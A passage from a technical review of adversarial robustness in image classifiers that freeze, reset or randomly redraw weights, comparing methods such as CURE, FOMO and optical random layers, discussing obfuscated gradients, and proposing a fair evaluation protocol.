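Gowda, Zonooz and Arani (2024), in *Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training*, began by freezing whole blocks. They trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images, reset some of its four blocks and trained those adversarially while the others stayed frozen. Training only the first block reduced both clean and robust accuracy, while training later blocks did less harm. Training blocks 2 and 3 worked best, giving higher clean and robust accuracy than adversarial training of the whole network, with little robust overfitting.

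The poor result for the first block matches Bakiskan and colleagues' tables, although it seems to contradict the view that early layers matter most. In those tables, adversarial training of the layers through stage 1 gave 13.58% robust accuracy and only 16.98% clean accuracy. Those layers contain about 1% of the weights, and the frozen layers after them were trained on ordinary features. The success of blocks 2 and 3 fits the 43.10% that Bakiskan and colleagues measured with a frozen, clean-trained first stage, but it is much harder to reconcile with Siddiqui and Breuel's claim that the earliest layers have to be retrained.

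Gowda and colleagues then replaced the fixed choice of blocks with a rule for individual weights. Their method, CURE, starts from a clean-trained network and gives each weight $w$ a score at every training step:

$$\alpha \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial w}\right| + (1-\alpha)\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x+\delta)}{\partial w}\right|.$$

A weight has a high score if changing it would strongly affect the loss on clean or adversarial images. In each layer, the weights with the lowest scores are frozen for that update. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and 30% of the weights are frozen.

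Suppose one weight has a clean gradient of 0.5 and an adversarial gradient of 0.1, and another has 0.1 and 0.3. With $\alpha = 0.1$, their scores are 0.14 and 0.28. If only one can change, it will be the second, because the score depends mostly on the adversarial gradient. The scores are recalculated at each step, so a weight that is frozen at one step may be trained at the next.

CURE has another component, called revision. A second copy of the network holds a slowly moving average of the weights, and an extra loss term keeps the training network's predictions close to the copy's. Gowda and colleagues tested the two components separately. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10, with AutoAttack at 8/255.

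| Training of ResNet-18 | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Neither component | 82.41 | 48.37 |
| Selective freezing only | 81.27 | 49.06 |
| Revision only | 83.28 | 47.35 |
| Both | 86.76 | 49.69 |

Selective freezing alone raised robust accuracy by 0.69 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.14 points. Most of CURE's advantage, which was mainly in clean accuracy, appeared only when both components were present. With 10% of weights fixed instead of 30%, accuracy under PGD rose from 54.92% to 55.65%, while clean accuracy fell from 86.76% to 85.15%.

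CURE prevented robust overfitting. On a PreActResNet-18, its AutoAttack accuracy was 50.23% both at its peak and at the end of training, whereas the accuracy of standard adversarial training fell from 48.21% to 42.46%. Other methods peaked slightly higher, the best at 50.74%, and lost less than a point by the end. On a larger Wide ResNet, CURE reached 52.10% against 52.95% for TRADES, but CURE's clean accuracy was 2.32 points higher. CURE is better described as a way to keep clean accuracy during adversarial training than as a way to increase robustness.

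### Resetting weights instead of fixing them

Ramkumar and colleagues addressed the same problem in nearly the opposite way, with a method called FOMO that deliberately erases part of what the network has learned. After 105 passes through the data, it resets a random 3.5% of the weights in the last two blocks every five passes, and the network then relearns. The early blocks train without resets, partly because Siddiqui and Breuel, and Bakiskan and colleagues, found evidence that these blocks contribute most to robustness.

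Resetting reduces overfitting because the later layers have the most capacity to memorise individual training images. With the full method, robust accuracy on training images fell from about 92% to 69%, while accuracy on test images rose. In a separate test, resetting half the weights of an early block lowered test accuracy and did little to stop memorisation. Consistent with this, Gowda and colleagues found that robust overfitting appeared when they trained only the last two blocks, and shrank when they froze those blocks and trained the first two.

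FOMO's accuracy under AutoAttack peaked at 51.37% and was 51.28% at the end of training, compared with 47.72% and 42.60% for standard adversarial training. Like CURE, FOMO also uses an averaged copy of the network and a loss that keeps predictions close to the copy's. Resets alone left the peak at 47.72% and raised the final accuracy to 44.63%, so they helped less than early stopping. Adding the averaged copy raised the two figures to 50.89% and 49.30%, and the extra loss accounted for the remaining gain.

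### Changing how frozen weights match features

In *Robustness Reprogramming for Representation Learning*, Hou, Torkamani and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network can become more robust without changing any of its learned weights. One version of their method keeps the weights fixed and improves robustness by changing the calculation that uses them.

An ordinary unit adds up $D$ products of weights $a_d$ and inputs $x_d$. The sum $z = \sum_d a_d x_d$ is also the value that minimises

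$$\sum_{d=1}^{D} \left(\frac{z}{D} - a_d x_d\right)^2.$$

Squaring gives outlying products a lot of influence. Hou and colleagues replace the square with an absolute value, which makes the best $z$ equal to $D$ times the median product. If the products are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the sum and five times the median are both 1.5. If an attacker raises the last product to 2.5, the sum becomes 3.5, but five times the median is still 1.5.

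The network approximates this value with a few rounds of weighted averaging, starting from the ordinary sum:

$$z \leftarrow D\,\frac{\sum_d v_d\, a_d x_d}{\sum_d v_d}, \qquad v_d = \frac{1}{|a_d x_d - z/D|}.$$

Products far from the current average receive little weight. Each layer's final output is $\lambda$ times the ordinary sum plus $1-\lambda$ times the robust version.

Hou and colleagues applied this to a three-layer network trained on clean MNIST digits, without further training. The table gives accuracy in per cent at several $L_\infty$ budgets.

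| Network | Clean | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ($\lambda = 1$) | 90.8 | 31.8 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| $\lambda = 0.8$ | 90.4 | 67.1 | 30.8 | 17.4 | 10.6 |
| $\lambda = 0.6$ | 88.1 | 75.3 | 49.0 | 31.0 | 22.0 |
| Robust version only ($\lambda = 0$) | 18.8 | 17.6 | 16.4 | 14.6 | 12.4 |
| Adversarially trained | 76.4 | 66.0 | 57.6 | 46.9 | 35.0 |

At a budget of 0.05, the mixture with $\lambda = 0.6$ more than doubled the original network's robust accuracy and beat adversarial training. Adversarial training was better at budgets from 0.10 to 0.25. At 0.30 the mixture was slightly ahead (12.4% against 9.1%), but both are close to the 10% expected from guessing. Both comparison networks are weak for MNIST, where even simple networks usually exceed 97% clean accuracy.

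The gain comes from the new calculation, not from freezing, since the original network has the same weights and is far less robust. The theory behind the calculation only partly fits the attack, because Hou and colleagues analyse what happens when a small share of the products is corrupted, but an $L_\infty$ attacker can change all of them. If every weight has the same magnitude, the attacker can raise every product in the example by 0.05, which raises both the sum and five times the median from 1.5 to 1.75. The robust version has an advantage only when the changes are uneven, as when a few large weights account for much of the sum.

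## What the attacker knows, and how a frozen defence must be tested

In most of the experiments so far, the attacker knew every frozen weight. Some designers instead keep the frozen weights secret. Random weights suit this because a developer can train the layers above them using only the frozen layer's outputs, whereas an attacker needs the weights themselves to compute the exact input gradient.

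### A frozen layer that nobody can read

Cappelli, Ohana and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness by Design through Analog Computing and Synthetic Gradients*, used a frozen layer made of hardware. Their optical processing unit sends light through a material that scatters it and measures the brightness on the other side. This computes

$$m = |Ux|^2,$$

where $x$ is a vector of zeros and ones, $U$ is a matrix of complex Gaussian random numbers set by the material, and the square applies to each entry. The developers know the distribution of the entries of $U$ but not their values.

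The unit sits after the convolutional layers of a VGG-16. A trained layer produces 512 numbers, a sign function turns them into bits, the unit turns the bits into 8,000 outputs, and a trained output layer computes the class scores. Clean accuracy stayed about the same.

Training the layers below the unit requires a workaround, because backpropagation would need the transpose of $U$. Direct feedback alignment multiplies the output error by a different, known random matrix and sends the result straight to the layer below the unit. Ordinary backpropagation then carries the error signal from that layer to the earlier ones.

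The protection depended on what the attacker knew and could do:

| Attacker's knowledge | Attack | Effect of the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except $U$ | 50-step PGD with approximate gradients | Accuracy 20 to 40 points higher |
| Network outputs, up to 15,000 queries | Combinatorial search at 8/256 | Success rate cut from 100% to 70% on CIFAR-10 and 76% on CIFAR-100 |
| Network outputs, up to 15,000 queries | Two gradient-estimation attacks at 8/256 | Success rate 5 and 10 points lower on CIFAR-10, about 1 point lower on CIFAR-100 |
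| A substitute VGG-16 | Transferred PGD examples | Accuracy 15 to 45 points higher on CIFAR-10, 3 to 10 on CIFAR-100 |

Cappelli and colleagues call the attack in the first row white-box, but it is gray-box by NIST's definition because the attacker lacks the frozen values. The attacker replaced the sign function with a smooth one and $U$ with an unrelated random matrix, or used the feedback signal from training. An unrelated matrix gives a poor search direction because it is independent of the real weights. For the same reason, De Palma and colleagues could guarantee robustness in directions chosen before the weights were drawn.

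The combinatorial search needs no gradient, and it fooled 70% of the correctly classified CIFAR-10 images even though the attacker did not know $U$. When Cappelli and colleagues tested the components separately, the random projection alone had almost no effect on this attack. Turning the features into bits cut the attack's success rate by 20 points, and combining the two cut it by 40. Against transferred examples, the protection came from feedback training alone, and adding the random projection reduced that protection.

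Someone with direct access to the unit can also estimate $U$ from its outputs. For a matrix with 10,000 inputs and 100,000 outputs, this took 72 minutes with a relative error of 32%, and reducing the error to 8% would take 19 hours. But the unit in the white-box experiments had only 512 inputs and 8,000 outputs. If the recovery time scales down as the researchers describe, the same estimates would take about 12 seconds and 3 minutes.

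Cappelli, Launay and colleagues (2021) followed up with *ROPUST*, which added the optical layer to nine adversarially trained networks. They froze the convolutional layers and trained only the new classifier, using clean CIFAR-10 images. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose, usually without lowering clean accuracy, but the attacker again had to approximate the gradient. In a simulation on one of the networks, accuracy under a gradient attack fell sharply when the matrix was disclosed. The gain against Square Attack, which uses no gradients, did not come from the optical layer, since retraining an ordinary classifier on the same frozen features also produced it.

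They also simulated an attacker with partial knowledge, who replaces $U$ with

$$U' = \alpha\, U \odot M + (1 - \alpha) R,$$

where $M$ selects the columns the attacker has recovered, $\alpha$ sets their precision and $R$ is random. Robust accuracy fell sharply once the attacker had even a rough estimate. According to Cappelli and colleagues, the best recovery algorithm stayed short of that point because it reproduced the unit's outputs better than the entries of $U$.

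This is a weak safeguard because an attacker needs only a matrix that reproduces the layer's outputs. Many matrices do, since multiplying any row of $U$ by a complex number of length 1 leaves $|Ux|^2$ unchanged. With any of these matrices, the attacker can build and attack a differentiable copy of the whole network. Cappelli and colleagues used the recovered matrix only to replace the transpose of $U$ in the backward pass.

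### Kerckhoffs's principle

In cryptography, Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should remain secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2016) apply this principle to neural networks in *Building Adversary-Resistant Deep Neural Networks without Security through Obscurity*. They argue that obscurity can add a layer of defence but should never be the only one. An attacker who learns how the defender trained a network can train another in the same way and use it to make adversarial examples.

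The optical unit's random matrix $U$ is random and replaceable, like a cryptographic key, but it protects the system less well. Changing the wavelength of the light produces a new matrix, and the developer then has to retrain only the classifier. A good cryptographic key is useless to someone who knows it only roughly, and attackers cannot break the system without it. In simulation, however, a rough estimate of $U$ was enough for an attack, and the query attack needed no estimate at all. Frozen weights in software are easier to steal than the optical matrix, because anyone who obtains the model file, or the random seed and the code that uses it, has all of them.

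### Why examples transfer

An example made on a substitute network fools the target if the two networks' scores fall in similar directions. Let $g$ be the input gradient of the target's score and $\theta$ the angle between $g$ and the substitute's gradient. If the target is roughly linear near the input, a step of length $\varepsilon$ against the substitute's gradient lowers the target's score by about

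$$\varepsilon\,\|g\|\cos\theta.$$

If the gradient of the attacker's surrogate network is at 60° to the target's, the attacker needs twice the perturbation budget of a white-box attack. Two untrained random networks have almost unrelated gradients, so adversarial examples rarely transfer between them. Training on similar data brings the gradients closer because both networks learn the same predictive features, including the non-robust ones described by Ilyas and colleagues.

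For a wide random features model, secrecy offers almost no protection. When a developer fits the output layer by least squares with a ridge penalty, the prediction depends on the frozen weights only through averages of the form

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \phi(w_j \cdot x)\,\phi(w_j \cdot x').$$

As the number of hidden units $m$ grows, each average approaches a value that depends on the distribution of the weights, not the particular draw. The typical error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m}$, so it is roughly 1% with 10,000 units. An attacker can draw new weights from the same distribution, train on similar data and get nearly the same function, unless the ridge penalty is so small that the fit magnifies these errors.

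A transfer test should therefore use a substitute that copies the defence. Cappelli and colleagues made their transferred examples on a VGG-16 without the optical layer, while their target's features came from feedback alignment. They suggest that their defence worked because examples made on features from backpropagation transfer poorly to features from feedback alignment. A substitute also trained by feedback alignment would have been a harder test.

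The strength of the attack also matters. Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2018), in *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness*, added slight random noise to a trained network's weights and raised its accuracy on transferred examples by as much as 74.2%. However, the attack was designed to find the smallest perturbation that works. This leaves the image barely across the decision boundary, where a slight change in the weights can undo the error. Examples pushed further across the boundary transferred more easily. Zhou and colleagues also proposed choosing a network at random from a pool for each query, but acknowledged that this depends on keeping some of the networks secret.

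### Weights redrawn at each use

Some defences, such as Dong and Xu's random filters, draw new random weights for each prediction instead of freezing them. The attacker then can't know which version of the network will process the altered image. Any robustness this gives comes from changing the weights between predictions, so it is not evidence that fixed random weights help.

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, tested this with networks trained normally on clean images. They had found that many blocks of a residual network can take random weights with little loss of accuracy, probably because skip connections carry most of the signal around them. For each prediction, they replaced the weights of one block in each of one or more stages with one of four stored sets of random weights. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the version that did best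 under PGD. That version changed one block in each of two stages.

| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights as trained | 91.05 | 12.75 | 0.33 |
| Two blocks with random weights | 87.70 | 71.18 | 9.65 |

The gain against FGSM was more than 58 points, but PGD still fooled the network on most images. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the method was not a sufficient defence against strong attackers, and added that attacks designed for random classifiers might break it completely. With four blocks per stage and four sets of weights per block, this network has only 256 versions, so an attacker could average the gradient over all of them.

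Ma, Dong and Xu, in *Adversarial Robustness through Random Weight Sampling* (2023), combined redrawn weights with adversarial training. Their method multiplies the input to one layer, entry by entry, by

$$W = \mu + \sigma \odot \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is fresh Gaussian noise. Training sets the mean $\mu$ and the spread $\sigma$, subject to a lower limit on the total spread. The table gives percentage accuracy for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

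| Network | Clean | FGSM | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 81.84 | 56.70 | 52.16 | 47.69 |
| Random weights, no lower limit on spread | 83.64 | 58.93 | 54.59 | 54.99 |
| Random weights with the lower limit | 83.69 | 66.49 | 69.48 | 73.56 |

In the first row, accuracy falls as the attacks get stronger. In the last row the order is reversed, so FGSM does the most damage and AutoAttack the least. Su and Kempe's noisy networks also scored higher under AutoAttack than under PGD. In Ma and colleagues' test, the attacker optimises a perturbation against one draw of the weights, and the network classifies the perturbed image with another. The 73.56% therefore largely measures how poorly adversarial examples transfer between draws.

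The middle row separates the effect of redrawing the weights from the effect of having extra weights. With no lower limit on the spread, training reduced most of it to nearly zero, so the weights became almost fixed. The gain under PGD was then 2.4 points, compared with 17.3 points when the weights kept changing.

### Obfuscated gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that many published defences had looked strong because of obfuscated gradients. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference that year and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of those seven completely and one partially, without exceeding the perturbation budgets in the original papers. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two that did not rely on obfuscated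 gradients, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

They describe three causes, each with its own remedy:

- A step in the network has no derivative, or a wrong one. The attacker runs the network normally but uses a smooth approximation of that step in the backward pass. The straight-through estimator used to train masks is a special case.
- The network is random, so the gradient from one draw misrepresents the others. The attacker averages gradients over many draws.
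- The computation is so deep, often because it contains an optimisation loop, that the gradient vanishes or explodes. The attacker rewrites the problem in variables that avoid the loop.

Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs of gradient obfuscation: single-step attacks do better than iterative ones, black-box attacks do better than white-box ones, very large budgets fail to bring accuracy to zero, random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, and a larger budget doesn't help the attacker. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it does not cover every case of obfuscation.

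*Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (Shor, Fetaya and colleagues, 2025) gives a more recent example, which involves fixed weights. The system represents each image as a small neural network that predicts brightness from pixel position. All images share one fixed set of weights. For each new image, ten gradient steps fit a vector of 512 numbers that adjusts the network's biases, and a classifier takes only that vector as input. An attacker has to differentiate through the fitting steps. The table gives percentage accuracy.

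| Attack | MNIST, 4/256 | MNIST, 32/256 | Fashion-MNIST, 4/256 | Fashion-MNIST, 32/256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6 | 97.6 | 89.1 | 89.1 |
| PGD through all fitting steps | 94.9 | 80.3 | 79.1 | 48.0 |
| PGD through short segments of the fitting | 93.9 | 69.8 | 79.0 | 34.1 |
| AutoAttack | 96.8 | 44.0 | 80.8 | 5.0 |
| Smooth approximation of the fitting | 9.5 | 7.6 | 16.7 | 15.9 |

At the smallest budget, AutoAttack left MNIST accuracy almost unchanged, but an attack that approximated the fitting as the identity function reduced accuracy to about chance. Shor and colleagues attribute the apparent robustness to obfuscated gradients. They still consider the computation needed for an attack a practical barrier, but the approximation avoids differentiating through the fitting steps. No single attack was strongest in every test. On Fashion-MNIST at 32/256, AutoAttack reduced accuracy more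 than the approximation did.

### Frozen designs that hide the gradient

Frozen weights appear in the input gradient as trained ones do, so the risk of gradient obfuscation comes from the operations around them. If a hidden unit applies tanh to a sum of 10, its slope is about $8 \times 10^{-9}$, and almost no gradient passes back through it to the input. Training could shrink weights that are large enough to cause this, but it doesn't update frozen ones.

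| Frozen design | Input gradient | What a test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights with ReLU | Exact and usually informative | Standard attacks |
| Learned mask over random weights | Exact, since the mask is constant during the attack | Standard attacks, with a check that the scores are not too large for the loss |
| Layers kept from earlier training | Exact, but the loss can go flat | A loss that compares class scores directly |
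| Tanh or sigmoid units with large random weights | Close to zero | Rescaled or smoother units in the backward pass, and gradient-free attacks |
| Cosine units with large random weights | Changes direction over short distances | Many starting points and gradient-free attacks |
| Features rounded or turned into bits | Zero almost everywhere | A smooth approximation in the backward pass |
| Noise added after fixed filters | Different at each use | Gradients averaged over many draws |
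| Secret weights | Unknown to the attacker | An attack with the weights disclosed |

A feature that can only be 0 or 1 has a slope of zero wherever it doesn't jump. Binary weights, like those Liu and colleagues used, don't create this problem, because a weight fixed at $+1$ or $-1$ still gives an exact derivative.

### A test for frozen defences

A fair test has to separate the effect of freezing from changes in architecture, losses of accuracy and failures of the attack. The following steps would do that for an image classifier:

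1. Train an unfrozen control with the same architecture, data and schedule. Any blur, noise, extra filters or normalisation in the frozen network belongs in the control too. The choice of baseline can change the result considerably. The average cost in clean accuracy that Bunzel measured for CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 rises from 7.59 to 12.01 points when the baseline is the best ordinary model instead of one with a similar architecture.
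2. Compare the networks at equal clean accuracy, for example by making the frozen network wider or using an earlier version of the control. Otherwise a frozen network that has learned less of the task may look more stable. Adversarially trained versions of both networks belong in the comparison as well, because the small-budget gains of frozen filters disappeared under adversarial training.
3. Give the attacker every frozen value. A second test can measure what secrecy adds, but its result should be reported separately.
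4. Measure robust accuracy at several budgets, from very small to very large. It should never rise with the budget. At an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can exceed 10% on ten equally common classes. A higher score means that the attack failed.
5. Run AutoAttack and at least one attack suited to the design, and count an image as robust only if it survives all of them. RobustBench also treats AutoAttack and such adaptive attacks as complementary, and restricts which models it admits because a standard attack is unreliable for some designs.
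6. Add a long gradient-free attack, and transfer examples from a network trained in the same way with newly drawn frozen weights. If either fools images that the white-box attacks missed, the white-box attacks need improvement.
7. Repeat the training with several random seeds, drawing new frozen weights each time, and report the spread. A favourable draw could otherwise pass for a property of freezing. Test images add uncertainty too. At 50% robust accuracy, the standard error is about 1.6 points with 1,000 images and 0.5 points with 10,000.

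The last step matters because many of the gains reported for freezing are only a few points, and small departures from the standard evaluation can shift scores slightly. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes tests on a quarter of the CIFAR images with three of AutoAttack's four attacks, and its scores were about half a point above the leaderboard's.

Any gain that remains should be judged against adversarial training. When Bunzel checked RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for 8/255 in July 2026, the average robust accuracy was 53.44% and the best model, a modified WideResNet-94-16, reached 75.28%. Fu and colleagues' best single masked network reached 48.91%. Ma and colleagues' larger network with redrawn weights scored 74.23% against AutoAttack, which would put it close to the top of the leaderboard, but it too did worse against FGSM (66.72%).
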